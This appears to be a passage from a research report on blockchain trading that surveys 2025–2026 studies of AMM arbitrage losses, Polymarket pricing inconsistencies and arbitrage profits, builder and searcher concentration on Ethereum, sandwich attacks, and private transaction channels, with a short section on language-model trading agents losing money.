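Ko and Jeong propose a simpler change that needs no outside information. Their pool makes only part of its reserves available in each block. After the jump from 2,000 to 2,200 USDC, a pool that exposes half of its reserves would sell its ETH over several blocks, at prices that gradually approach 2,200. It would lose about 3,177 USDC in total instead of 4,765. In the meantime, the pool would hold more ETH than intended, and ordinary traders would have only half as much liquidity in each block.

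The best measurements are of active quoting, in which a professional operator trades with its own tokens and updates the price without waiting for a trade. *Active Liquidity On Chain* (Solmaz, Heimbach and Milionis, 2026) tracked AMMs that work this way, called proprietary AMMs, on three blockchains between September 2025 and August 2026. On Solana, proprietary AMMs handled an average of $1.12 billion a day in the main trading pair, and ordinary AMMs handled $292 million. The table shows, in basis points, each kind of pool's average profit two seconds after a trade and what it charged on trades made while the outside price was steady, which are a rough stand-in for trades by ordinary users.

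| | Solana | Base | Monad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, proprietary AMMs | +0.37 | +1.19 | +1.69 |
| Profit, ordinary AMMs | −0.22 | −0.62 | −2.06 |
| Charge in steady markets, proprietary AMMs | 0.26 | 1.26 | 1.62 |
| Charge in steady markets, ordinary AMMs | 2.59 | 1.38 | 8.60 |

Each price update costs far less than a swap, so operators can afford to update often. Tessera, the largest operator on Base, changes its price almost twice per block on average. Solmaz and colleagues decoded Tessera's program and found that it also protects itself by charging extra when its quote is old, when the trader has paid for an early place in the block, or when the trader's address is on a penalty list. Tessera earned 1.29 basis points on trades that involved no other exchange on the blockchain, but it would have lost about 1 basis point on them without the extra charges.

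Some of the profit comes from the timing of fee changes, which is harder to defend. Tessera tends to lower its fee at the end of a block, when trading services read its quotes, and raise it early in the next. Only 39% of trades got the price shown at the end of the previous block, and the average trade got a price 1.08 basis points worse than the one shown.

Active quoting avoids the loss but doesn't help passive providers, since the operator uses its own money and keeps the profit. It may even hurt them. On Solana, trades made while the outside price was steady were 32% of the volume at proprietary AMMs but only 9% at ordinary ones. As proprietary AMMs draw these harmless trades away with better prices, ordinary pools are left with a larger share of arbitrage and less fee income to offset the losses.

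## Who pays when prediction-market prices do not add up?

A prediction market lets people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens. When the prices of related shares contradict each other, anyone who buys the right combination makes a guaranteed profit. The bets on the other side form a Dutch book, which means that together they lose money whatever happens. The loss may fall on several traders who each set only one of the prices.

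On Polymarket, the best-known prediction market that uses a blockchain, every question has two kinds of share. A YES share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and a NO share pays the reverse. Because exactly one of them pays, Polymarket lets anyone lock up $1 of USDC to receive one YES and one NO share, or return a pair to get $1 back. Traders post offers at prices they choose. The company's computers match the offers, and the trades settle on the Polygon blockchain.

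Suppose candidates A, B and C are running in an election. The outcomes are exclusive if at most one candidate can win, and exhaustive if one of the three must win. If both conditions hold, one YES share in each candidate pays $1 in total, so the three prices should sum to $1. If sellers ask 30, 35 and 30 cents, a trader can buy the set for 95 cents and make 5 cents whoever wins. If the prices are 35, 40 and 30 cents, which sum to $1.05, the trader can buy one NO share in each candidate instead. These would cost 65, 60 and 70 cents, or $1.95 in total, and two of them must pay $1 each, so the trader again makes 5 cents.

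A bookmaker who sold $1 bets on the three possible outcomes of an event for 30, 35 and 30 cents would lose 5 cents on every full set. The same reasoning applies to more complicated bets. Cotton (2026) shows in *Non-Convex Market Makers* that if no consistent set of probabilities could produce the quoted prices, some combination of shares costs less than its minimum payout. A large enough trading fee removes this profit, so the prices can stay inconsistent.

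### The conversion that Polymarket supports

NO shares on A and B together always pay the same as $1 in cash plus a YES share on C:

| Winner | NO on A | NO on B | Both NO shares | $1 plus YES on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | $1 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| C | $1 | $1 | $2 | $2 |

This follows from two facts: a NO share is worth $1 minus the matching YES share, and all the YES shares together are worth $1. With $n$ outcomes, NO shares on any $m$ of them satisfy

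$$\text{NO}_1+\dots+\text{NO}_m = (m-1)+\text{YES}_{m+1}+\dots+\text{YES}_n.$$

Since November 2023, a Polymarket program has let traders convert NO shares on several outcomes into cash and YES shares on the remaining outcomes. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and their YES shares trade at 35, 40 and 30 cents. A trader can buy NO on A and B for $1.25, convert them into $1 and a YES share on C, and sell that share for 30 cents. The trader makes 5 cents within seconds and can use the money again.

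Polymarket has no program for the reverse conversion, from cash and YES shares into NO shares. When the YES prices for A, B and C are 30, 35 and 30 cents, $1 plus a YES share on C costs $1.30, while NO shares on A and B sell for $1.35. A trader can't turn the first set into the second, so to be sure of the profit they have to buy all three YES shares and wait for the result.

*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) tests whether it matters that traders can convert shares in only one direction. The study rebuilt Polymarket's order books for a sample of hours between April 14 and May 19, 2026, and looked for price gaps larger than the fees. YES shares were too cheap in 2,098 episodes and NO shares in only 36, so violations were far rarer where traders could convert. They may also have been shorter there, but the evidence is thin.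 Among the episodes with a known start and end, the median length was 16 seconds when YES shares were too cheap and 8 seconds when NO shares were, but the NO figure rests on only five episodes. Another 366 episodes lasted at least 50 minutes.

Polymarket's older markets, which ran on constant-product AMMs with no converter until late 2022, offer a rough comparison. Violations there were about equally common on both sides, and around 40% stayed open for more than 50 minutes. Thin trading could explain why they lasted so long, but it less easily explains why they were about as common on one side as on the other.

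Gebele and colleagues also built a prototype of the missing converter. It uses about 10% more computation than the existing one for an event with five outcomes. Polymarket would first have to settle which candidates are real, because some events include unused placeholders. A NO share on a placeholder that cannot win is certain to pay out, so a converter that issued such shares would give money away.

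### $40 million or $1 million?

The best-known estimate of arbitrage profits on Polymarket comes from Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*. They studied markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025, a period that included the US presidential election, and estimated that traders made $39.6 million:

| Strategy | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Buying YES and NO on one question for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
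| Selling YES and NO on one question for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
| Buying YES on every outcome of an event | $11.1 million |
| Buying NO on every outcome of an event | $17.3 million |
| Selling YES or NO across the outcomes of an event | $0.6 million |
| Combining shares from two related markets | $0.1 million |

The last row covers related markets, such as one on who wins an election and another on the winning margin. The price of a Republican win should equal the combined price of all the Republican margins. The ten most profitable accounts made $8.2 million, or about 21% of the total. The top account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, an average profit of about $500 per transaction.

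Gebele and colleagues found much less profit in a larger dataset. Their main sample covers 259 million trades in 32,702 events listed up to the end of 2025. They estimate that traders made $1.086 million from conversions and about $32,000 from complete sets held until settlement, a figure that includes $3,639 from the older AMM markets. Only $206,000 of the conversion profit came from converting full sets of NO shares into cash. Most of the rest came from partial conversions, which leave the trader with YES shares, and Gebele and colleagues had to estimate what some of those were worth. Ten addresses took about 75% of the conversion profit. The median profit on a conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to 8 cents by early 2026, probably because competition grew.

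For the same 12 months that Saguillo and colleagues studied, the stricter method gives $291,424, less than 1% of their figure. The two studies count different things:

| | Saguillo and colleagues | Gebele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| YES and NO on a single question | Included | Excluded |
| Time allowed between purchases | 950 blocks | 5 blocks before a conversion, or 10 minutes for a complete set |
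| Unlikely outcomes missing from the set | Allowed, at an estimated price | Not allowed |
| Evidence required | Trades whose prices imply a profit | A recorded conversion or a complete set |

Trades in YES and NO on a single question account for $10.6 million of the difference. Gebele and colleagues exclude these trades because Polymarket treats YES and NO as two views of one order book, so an offer to buy YES at 40 cents also appears as an offer to sell NO at 60 cents. They compared the two views for a week in May 2026, across 308 million messages, and found only 20 mismatches, all of which looked like data-feed glitches.

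The time window may explain how traders could still appear to make millions this way. Saguillo and colleagues group an account's trades if they fall within 950 blocks, which they put at about an hour, though at two seconds per block it would be closer to half an hour. Suppose a trader buys YES at 55 cents, news pushes the price to 65 cents, and the trader then buys NO at 35 cents. The pair costs 90 cents and will pay $1. The method counts this as arbitrage, even though the YES and NO prices summed to $1 throughout and the trader would have lost money if the news had gone the other way. It also does not subtract the losses on pairs that cost more than $1.

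Similarly, buying YES on every likely candidate but skipping the outsiders is a very good bet rather than pure arbitrage, because the trader loses if an outsider wins.

The lower figure is therefore closer to what traders earned from true Dutch books. It is probably too low, because it excludes traders who took 11 minutes to assemble a set or sold the shares later without converting them. The $39.6 million is better read as profit from trades that resemble arbitrage, many of which carried some risk.

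### Inconsistencies that go unpunished

Inconsistent prices cost nobody money until someone trades against them, and often the trade is too small to be worthwhile. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, recorded order books for 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. They compared bets on which team would win with bets on the margin. A team that wins by two or more points has also won the game, so winning by two or more can't be more likely than winning. When the prices implied otherwise, a trader could buy "team A wins" and "team A does not win by two or more" for less than $1 in total, and at least one of the two had to pay $1.

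The study found 290 such episodes, mostly in the last minutes of play, with a median return of about 1%. During games, the median episode lasted 16 seconds. In 77% of the episodes, the number of shares on offer limited the trade to an average of about 15 shares, which would earn about 15 cents at a 1% return. Both bets would have paid if team A had won by exactly one point, but this never happened.

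The trader also has to buy each share separately. If one order fails, the trader is left with an ordinary bet, whereas the early Ethereum bots could buy and resell a token in a single transaction that either worked completely or not at all.

Some inconsistencies are hard to find. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model check 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US elections for logical links. It reported links in 1,576 pairs, but only 13 of those met their definition. The model sometimes confused the popular vote with the electoral college, or Senate races with House races. A trader who relied on its output would have bought many sets that did not guarantee a profit.

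*Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets* (Shi et al., 2026) later identified far more logical links, 1.9 million among more than 255,000 contracts. In a simulation on Polymarket's order books, an ideal arbitrageur earned 3.5% a week after fees. This is an upper bound, because the simulated trader took every share on offer at every opportunity. Price gaps lasted longer and attracted fewer traders where the links were harder to find and costlier to trade on.

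Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on how long the trader must wait for settlement. The 95-cent set returns 5.3%, which is excellent if the election is next month. But if the result is more than about 16 months away, a trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere would make more there.

*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) measures how much the delay before payout affects prices. One Polymarket question asked whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and for months the NO shares traded at about 96 cents. Buyers may have been almost certain of the answer but still wanted a return of about 4% for locking up their money for most of a year. Across markets with a nearly certain outcome, Gebele and Matthes estimate that prices implied an average return of about 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method. Some of that return may reflect remaining doubt about the outcome.

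A trader whose probabilities sum to exactly 100% could therefore sensibly price a set of YES shares at 96 cents when settlement is a year away. Conversion shrinks the discount because it frees most of the money early. NO shares on seven of eight candidates convert immediately into $6 and one YES share, so only the last dollar is tied up until settlement. Polymarket also pays 4% a year on some long-running positions, which lowers the cost of waiting.

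Even the rule that prices should sum to $1 depends on how Polymarket words and settles a question. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that some grouped questions allow more than one correct answer, so a trader who bought NO on every answer could lose money. A market that allows only one correct answer can also fail to match the event. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners at the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, but only one outcome in Polymarket's market could pay.

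### A certain loss shared by consistent traders

The three YES prices in the election example need not come from one person. Each of these traders has probabilities that sum to 100%, and each sells a share for 5 cents more than they think it is worth:

| Trader | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25% | 40% | 35% | YES on A for 30 cents |
| Ben | 35% | 30% | 35% | YES on B for 35 cents |
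| Carla | 40% | 35% | 25% | YES on C for 30 cents |

An arbitrageur buys all three shares for 95 cents. If A wins, Ana loses 70 cents, while Ben gains 35 and Carla gains 30. The group loses 5 cents whoever wins, but none of the three faces a certain loss or has made an inconsistent bet. The Dutch book is against the market as a whole, and Ana, Ben and Carla could have avoided it only by comparing their prices before they traded.

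Other traders lose because they are slow to update their offers. In one of the basketball games, a late blowout led market makers to withdraw their quotes, which left old, mispriced offers for faster traders to take. The traders who had posted them lost for much the same reason as a passive liquidity provider whose pool still shows an outdated price.

In the most extreme cases, it is harder to tell who lost money. One account in the data of Saguillo and colleagues bought both YES and NO shares for less than 2 cents each and made $58,983 from a single trade. Somebody sold shares worth $1 a pair for under 4 cents, perhaps by mistake. Gebele and colleagues excluded from their total a similar case in which three addresses made an apparent $381,748 in seven minutes in December 2025. The researchers suspect that related addresses were passing money to each other, in which case there may have been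 no real loser.

Both studies add up what arbitrageurs gained but don't trace who paid. To find an incoherent trader, a researcher would need to look for a single wallet that sold a complete set of outcomes at about the same time for less than the set's guaranteed payout, where the delay before payout doesn't explain the discount. Even that would be imperfect evidence, since several people can share a wallet.

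### AI agents on Polymarket

The 2026 evidence on AI agents mostly concerns ordinary bets rather than arbitrage. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading language models real money to trade on Polymarket and on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. Between February 9 and March 9, the models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket and 22.6% on Kalshi. On Polymarket, the worst model lost 2.7%, and the best broke even because it made no trades. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which describes an AI agent with a live Polymarket account, cites another benchmark in which most models lost money once the test included realistic trading conditions.

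The gap between the two exchanges is weak evidence about the effects of regulation, because the models were limited to 29 series of markets on Kalshi but could search all of Polymarket for bets.

The models in the experiment also had little chance to act as arbitrageurs. Their instructions described two ways to make money, betting on outcomes and trading on price movements. They made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, far too slowly to exploit the gaps in the basketball markets. Some of the accounts that profited from arbitrage in the study by Saguillo and colleagues traded as often as bots, but their trades do not show whether a language model or fixed rules made the decisions.

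An AI agent can lose money on such bets even if its probabilities are consistent. Other traders may have better estimates, and trading itself is expensive. The gap between buying and selling prices in these markets is often 2 to 5 cents, so an agent that buys a share at 50 cents and immediately sells it may get only 48 cents back.

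## How concentrated are the traders and block builders who take the profits?

A few addresses took most of the conversion profit on Polymarket, and Ethereum's MEV is similarly concentrated. Three searchers collect most of the revenue from price gaps between exchanges, and the builder Titan produces nearly half of the blocks. But they keep less than half of what they collect, because competitive bidding passes the rest to validators.

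### Where a dollar of MEV goes

The winning searcher's profit depends on its advantage over the runner-up. Suppose an AMM is selling ETH too cheaply. Searcher A could make $100 by trading first, and searcher B, who has higher costs, could make $80. Each offers the builder a tip for first place. B won't offer more than $80, so A wins by offering slightly more and keeps almost $20. If B were as efficient as A, the winning tip would be close to $100, leaving the winner with almost nothing.

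Builders bid in much the same way. A builder who will collect $300 in tips and fees from a block can outbid a rival who will collect $280 by offering the proposer just over $280.

Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, estimated searchers' revenue from arbitrage between AMMs and centralised exchanges. They identified 7.2 million arbitrages by 19 searchers between August 2023 and March 2025. Only the AMM trade appears on the blockchain, so they valued the other half at Binance prices a moment later. For each searcher, they used the delay at which its trades were typically most profitable, such as 0.5 seconds for the trading firm SCP and 1.5 seconds for its rival Wintermute. The estimated revenue totalled $233.8 million. This is an upper estimate for the trades covered, because it ignores the effect of the searchers' own orders on Binance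 prices.

The searchers paid about $143.7 million of this to builders, or 61%. Over the same period, the three largest builders passed on about 83% of their revenue from all sources to proposers. If they passed on arbitrage tips at the same rate, each dollar was divided like this:

| Recipient | Share of each dollar |
|---|---|
| Searcher | 39 cents |
| Builder | 10 cents |
| Validator who proposed the block | 51 cents |

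The split is approximate, partly because a builder can secretly return some of a tip to the searcher. Some searchers and builders also belong to the same business, so the tip only moves money within it. SCP paid beaverbuild, its own builder, nearly 90% of its revenue from trades in beaverbuild's blocks. Beaverbuild made a profit of $66.7 million from its blocks, about six times what SCP kept from its trades in them.

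### How concentrated is block building?

A builder's market share is the percentage of blocks it produces. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all the market shares. Three builders with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give an index of 2,500 + 900 + 400, or 3,800. Ten equal builders give 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated (*The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, 2026).

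Ethereum's builder market passed that level quickly. Zhang and colleagues report that no builder had more than 20% of the market in late 2022. By September 2024, Titan and beaverbuild together had 87.7%, which implies an index of at least 3,845. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives an average of 3,186 for January 2024 to April 2025. That is about 2.5 times the figure for the miners who produced blocks before Ethereum switched to validators in September 2022.

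The most recent shares, from *No Place to Hide*, cover November 2025 to April 2026:

| Builder | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Titan | 47.7% |
| BuilderNet (three operators) | 24.5% |
| Quasar | 15.0% |
| beaverbuild | 1.4% |
| Others | 11.4% |

BuilderNet, a shared builder that has absorbed most of beaverbuild's business, runs on secure hardware meant to hide transactions from its operators. These shares give an index of about 3,100 if BuilderNet counts as one builder, or 2,750 if its operators count separately. Including the "others" would add at most 130. The market is therefore less concentrated than in September 2024, but its index is still far above 1,800.

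Private deals help explain why new builders struggle. Zhang and colleagues divided Ethereum's transactions into 164,249 streams, each aimed at a particular program, and looked for streams that favoured certain builders. A stream favours a builder if it pays them a disproportionate share of its tips, such as 95% to a builder with 40% of the market. They found 75 exclusive streams, which provided 71% of builders' trading-related revenue between September 2023 and August 2025. Their measure gives more weight to streams that pay more, so the 71% is partly a result of the method.

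A new builder needs these streams to win blocks, but searchers prefer to send them to builders who already win. For Titan and beaverbuild, market share at first rose and fell with income from these streams. That link later weakened. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that both builders had become established enough to do without a steady supply of exclusive streams.

### Searchers with a builder of their own

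Wintermute and SCP each took about 30% of the arbitrage revenue that Wu and colleagues measured, and an anonymous searcher they call Kayle took another 12%. The shares of all 19 searchers give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,120 for the whole period. By the first quarter of 2025, the top three had around 90% of the revenue, which implies an index of at least 2,700. The number of active major searchers had fallen from 23 to 11.

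All three leaders have close ties to a builder. SCP is integrated with the builder beaverbuild, and Wintermute with rsync. Kayle appears to be independent but pays Titan about twice as much as it pays all other builders combined. These three and three smaller searchers who send most of their trades to one builder took about 75% of the revenue.

The three leading searchers kept about 29% of their revenue after paying for their places in the block, while the other 16 kept 63%. Smaller searchers tend to trade obscure tokens, where price gaps are wider and they probably face fewer rivals. One small searcher, however, paid Titan $353,100 for trades that earned an estimated $173,400. It may have received a hidden rebate, or the revenue estimate may be too low.

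Wu and colleagues argue that Kayle and Titan helped each other grow. Over 122 days in mid-2024, Titan built more blocks on days when Kayle's trades in Titan's blocks made up a larger share of all arbitrage volume (a correlation of 0.74). Some of this correlation is automatic, because when Titan wins more blocks for any reason, more of Kayle's trades land in them. Canidio and Pahari provide better evidence. In the eight-minute sample of losing blocks they examined, Kayle's trades appeared only in Titan's blocks.

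### Would built-in separation help?

The division of work between builders and proposers currently depends on software outside Ethereum's protocol and on relays that both sides have to trust. The division was meant to let small validators share in MEV without learning to build profitable blocks themselves. Most of the money reaches validators, but block building has become concentrated instead.

An Ethereum upgrade called Glamsterdam would write the separation between proposers and builders into the protocol, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Enters Final Devnet Phase With 200M Gas-Limit Target*. Proposers could then accept a builder's bid without relying on a relay. Developers plan to activate the upgrade on a test network on December 15, 2026, but have not set a date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi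 Testnet Activation* (2026). The upgrade has not yet affected the market on the main network.

The upgrade may not reduce concentration much, because searchers and builders make their private deals before the bidding starts. Zhang and colleagues blame the separation itself, which they say favours large builders, gives some builders better information than others and makes entry difficult. BuilderNet tries more directly to share block building among several operators, but *Boost+* (2026) notes that BuilderNet has no formal way to reward operators who develop better methods.

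### Who runs the sandwich bots?

Counting bots can greatly overstate the number of attackers, because one person can run several. *No Place to Hide* tried to identify the operators behind attacks on trades that were supposed to be protected, such as those sent through private channels. The table also includes Ethereum's public mempool for comparison.

| Trades attacked | Bots | Likely operators | Largest operator's share of attacks |
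|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, private | 7 | 1 | 100% |
| Tron | 12 | 4 | 50% |
| Base | 4 | 3 | 77% |
| Solana | 8,631 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ethereum, public | 195 | Unknown | At least 55% |

On Ethereum, the seven bots that specialised in private trades had similar code. One wallet deployed six of them and funded the wallet that deployed the seventh. Six of the seven operated in turn, with one usually starting in the same week another stopped. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration would be about 3,250 if each bot were a separate business, but it is 10,000 if a single operator ran them all.

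Nine of the 12 bots on Tron may have a single owner. All nine received their first money from the same wallet within 38 days, and that wallet had funded only 15 addresses in total. No two of the nine ever attacked the same pool, as one would expect if a single owner wanted to avoid bidding against itself.

On Solana, the study counted 8,631 trading wallets but did not group them by owner, so it detected at most that many operators. The attacks were spread over many wallets, with about 93% coming from 2,345 wallets that had each made at least 1,000 attacks.

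Mancino and Rezzoli also found that a few bots made most of the attacks on private Ethereum trades in November and December 2024. One bot made 1,901 of the 2,932 attacks they identified, or 65%, and the next made 229. They suggest that few operators have the infrastructure and access these attacks require. But according to *No Place to Hide*, gaps in the mempool records made some public trades look private. The 65% may partly reflect attacks on public trades, most of which also came from one bot.

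### What happens to profits when more bots can see the victim?

Ethereum sometimes drops a block published too late to gather enough votes. The transactions in it have to wait for another block, but anyone who received the dropped block can read them, including those that users had sent privately. Some of them then appear in the public mempool, while others stay visible only to searchers who track dropped blocks.

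*No Place to Hide* found 2,875 private trades that were sandwiched after a dropped block had exposed them. It compares attacks on the 2,082 that had reappeared in the public mempool with attacks on the 793 that had not. The profit figures cover 1,178 of the 2,576 attacks, because many of the others hit several pools at once and shared a single fee.

| | Reappeared in the public mempool | Visible only in the dropped block |
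|---|---|---|
| Attacks with profit figures | 586 | 592 |
| Profit before fees | $119,176 | $160,672 |
| Share of that profit spent on fees | 76% | 11% |
| Median profit after fees | $0.01 | $37.31 |
| Attackers | 87 bots | One bot hit 55% of victims, and the top five hit 82% |

Attacks earned similar amounts before fees, averaging $203 in the public group and $271 in the other, but the fees differed. The typical winner spent almost everything it gained on fees when dozens of bots could see the victim, and kept most of the money when few could. Average profits after fees were about $49 and $242, higher than the medians because a few attacks were very profitable.

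This is the most direct evidence of competition between attackers, but the trades that reappeared in the public mempool were not a random sample. Nearly all the victims' trades reappeared there until early 2025, so those that did not are mostly from later, when Ethereum's fees were lower. Timing can make a large difference. One bot run by the operator of the seven private-trade bots spent 86% of its profit on fees in late 2024, while another spent 37% between November 2025 and June 2026. Lower network fees could explain some of the gap between 76% and 11%, but they less easily explain why the typical public attack came within a cent of breaking even, a result that close bidding would produce. Comparing the two groups month by month would help separate these causes.

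Victims gain nothing from this competition, because the higher fees go to builders and validators.

### Do a few winners mean strong selection?

If exploitation pushes agents to improve, the effects might show first among searchers, who compete for the same profits in every block. A small number of winners could mean either that many searchers tried and the best survived, or that most never had a chance to compete.

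In arbitrage between exchanges, both explanations have some support. Half of the major searchers disappeared, and the survivors pay out most of their revenue, which looks like intense competition. But the three leaders also have privileged relationships with builders. A searcher who left may have been worse at finding price gaps, or may have been unable to get its trades into Titan's blocks.

A barrier to entry better explains the concentration of sandwich attacks on Ethereum's private trades, since most searchers probably can't see those trades in time. *No Place to Hide* counts only bots with at least 100 attacks, of which at least 60% were profitable, so it could miss bots that failed. Yet removing the profit requirement adds only one bot, and halving the attack minimum adds none. Bots that gave up after a few attempts would still be missing, but there is no sign of a large group that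 kept trying and losing.

Strong selection doesn't seem to explain the leading bot's position on Tron either. The bot made more than three times as much before fees as any other, but its 74% success rate was the lowest. It started in August 2024 and had no rivals for about six months.

On Solana, fees took only 10% of what thousands of attacking wallets earned, although competition among so many might be expected to bid away their profits. Each wallet may see only some of the victims, or attackers may make payments that the study could not observe. The number of attackers is therefore not enough to show that they compete fiercely or that they are skilled.

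None of these measures shows how often naive traders are attacked. A bot with no rivals gives an index of 10,000 whether it attacks one trade in a million or every other trade. On Ethereum's private channels, the single operator averaged fewer than 100 attacks per active day, while Solana's many wallets averaged about 25,600. Arbitrum had no persistent attackers, so it has no index.

Measuring the pressure on naive traders requires knowing what share of their trades is attacked and how much of their money they lose. Mancino and Rezzoli provide a partial answer. Most of the sandwiched addresses in their data were hit only one to three times, and the median loss on a private trade was about $27. Such losses would rarely have forced those traders out of the market unless they had very little money.

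## Do private transaction channels protect traders?

Private channels prevent most sandwich attacks on Ethereum, but a trader who uses one has to trust several businesses that can read the trade. Some of these trades are still attacked. On Solana, which has no network-wide mempool, attackers have carried out tens of millions of sandwich attacks.

### How a trade reaches a builder privately

A wallet sends its transactions to a web address called an RPC endpoint. To use a private channel, the user or the wallet's developer replaces the usual address with one from a service such as Flashbots Protect or MEV Blocker. Privy, which supplies wallets to app developers, shows them how to do this in a few lines of code. The developer of an AI trading agent can make the same change in the software around the model.

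By default, Flashbots Protect sends the trade only to Flashbots' own builder, according to Flashbots' *Settings Guide*. The service tries to get the trade into a block for 25 blocks, about five minutes, and then drops it. A faster mode sends the trade to every registered builder, so more companies can read it. Users can also let the service send the trade to the public mempool after 25 blocks, or when the next proposer does not accept builders' blocks. This fallback saves time because about 10% of Ethereum blocks contain no private transactions, but the trade loses its protection.

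Many of these services also run an order-flow auction, which sells searchers the right to trade immediately after the user, known as back-running. In the earlier example, the trader's purchase of 47.62 ETH pushed the pool's price from 2,000 to 2,205 USDC. If ETH still costs 2,000 USDC elsewhere, a searcher can buy 47.62 ETH there for 95,238 USDC, sell it to the pool for 100,000 and make 4,762 USDC. The back-run does not harm the trader, who has already received the quoted amount. The user typically gets 90% of the winning bid, so if competition raised that bid to the full profit, the trader would get back 4,286 USDC.

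However, searchers need to know something about a trade before they can bid, and the same information can help them to sandwich it. The auctions handle this problem in different ways:

| Service | What searchers see | What is meant to prevent an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flashbots Protect, default | An identifier, the pool, and the fact that someone is swapping | Searchers lack the details |
| Flashbots Protect, fast mode | Everything except the signature, but only for programs on secure hardware | The hardware keeps the details from the searchers themselves for five minutes |
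| MEV Blocker | The trade without its signature or slippage tolerance, mixed with fake trades | Searchers cannot tell which trades are real |
| Blink | The full trade | Blink approves each searcher |

Without the signature, a searcher can't place the user's trade in its own sequence of transactions. MEV Blocker's *Order flow auction* explains that the service restores the signature only after searchers have submitted their bids, and discards bids on fake trades. Users who don't want to share anything with searchers can choose MEV Blocker's "full privacy" endpoint, which pays no rebates.

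Even then, users have to trust the service's operator and the builders, who see the whole trade. On Base and Arbitrum, they have to trust the network's operator instead, and on Solana and Monad, they have to trust the validators.

### Why do firms offer protection?

No regulator requires these services, and most users pay nothing for them. The firms offer them because private trades are valuable to builders, who need trades that their rivals lack in order to win blocks. Flashbots sends trades to its own builder first. MEV Blocker charges builders for access and requires them to post a bond. It passes part of the fees to the wallets that supply the trades. Its auction page lists this share as 90% of the fees attributable to a wallet's trades, but its overview lists 50%.

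*Private MEV Protection RPCs* (Vinyas and Janicot, 2025) describes a less generous arrangement at Blink and at Merkle, a similar service that merged into Blink in 2026. Builders had to pay these services the back-run money plus 90% of the user's original priority fee (the tip for quick inclusion). The services paid an agreed amount in dollars to wallets that had registered for refunds, paid other wallets nothing, and kept the surplus.

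Vinyas and Janicot also sent 273 identical transactions through each of the four services in December 2024 and January 2025. Back-runs earned an average of 0.0035 ETH per swap through MEV Blocker, two to four times as much as through the others. Swaps between ETH and USDC produced no back-runs, because the pools were deep enough to absorb them. MEV Blocker also gave slightly better prices, but the differences were too small to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. Both researchers work for CoW DAO, which helped develop MEV Blocker.

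The business model gives firms a reason to keep their users' trust, since a wallet provider can switch to a rival by changing one address. This incentive works only if wallet providers notice the attacks, and a sandwiched trade looks much like one that got a bad price by chance.

### How much does a private channel help?

The data that Mancino and Rezzoli collected for November and December 2024 allow a rough comparison of public and private trades on Ethereum:

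| | Public mempool | Private channels |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps, including sandwiched ones | 3.65 million | 8.77 million |
| Sandwiched trades | 123,030 | 3,126 |
| Share sandwiched | 1 in 30 | 1 in 2,800 |

By this measure, a private swap was almost 100 times less likely to be sandwiched. The benefit for an ordinary user is probably smaller, because many private swaps come from professional traders who would be hard to attack anyway. But the measure also understates the benefit, since some of the victims counted as private were really public, as noted earlier.

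The longest study of attacks on protected trades, *No Place to Hide*, covers six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026. It looks for a wallet or program that buys a token in a pool and sells almost the same amount back within five blocks (on Solana, up to two validators' turns later), with someone else's purchase in between. It never counts the same transaction as both an attacker's trade and a victim's. The study then keeps only persistent bots, using the tests described earlier for number of attacks, success rate and share of swaps. On Ethereum, at least two thirds of a bot's attacks must also target only private trades.

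| Blockchain | Attacks on protected trades | Profitable before fees | Total profit after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28,042,725 | 88.0% | $345.2 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 95.4% | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 91.9% | $254,566 |
| Base | 1,889 | 97.2% | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum | 0 | – | – |
| Monad | 0 | – | – |

The total is just over $346 million, and all but about $0.9 million of it came from Solana. Over the same three years, there were 1.8 million attacks in Ethereum's public mempool, 58 times as many as the bots that specialised in private trades carried out. This ratio again suggests that private channels protect traders substantially, but it leaves out private trades that ordinary public-mempool bots happened to hit and those exposed by dropped blocks.

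Attackers also place their trades less precisely when they can't see everything. In the public mempool, a bot usually trades directly before and after the victim. On private Ethereum trades, the median gap was 58 transactions before the victim and 131 after, and about half of the attacks spanned more than one block. These gaps give other traders time to interfere. Another swap in the same pool came between the bot's two trades in 96% of unprofitable attacks but 22% of profitable ones.

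### Where do Ethereum's private trades become visible?

Attacks were not concentrated in any one builder's blocks, though builders are the obvious suspects. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the share of attacks that occurred in blocks built by Titan, the largest builder, was only 13% to 24% higher than Titan's share of blocks.

The order-flow auctions are a more likely source. About 63% of the victims' trades appear in the records of at least one auction. From August 2025, when records for Blink begin, auctions account for 17,889 of 21,847 victims, and Blink handled 86% of those. An approved Blink searcher sees enough to plan an attack. Traders can also be exposed when a wallet sends the same trade to two services at once, perhaps to get it into a block sooner. Each service hides different details, so a searcher who watches both may be able to work out what each one hides.

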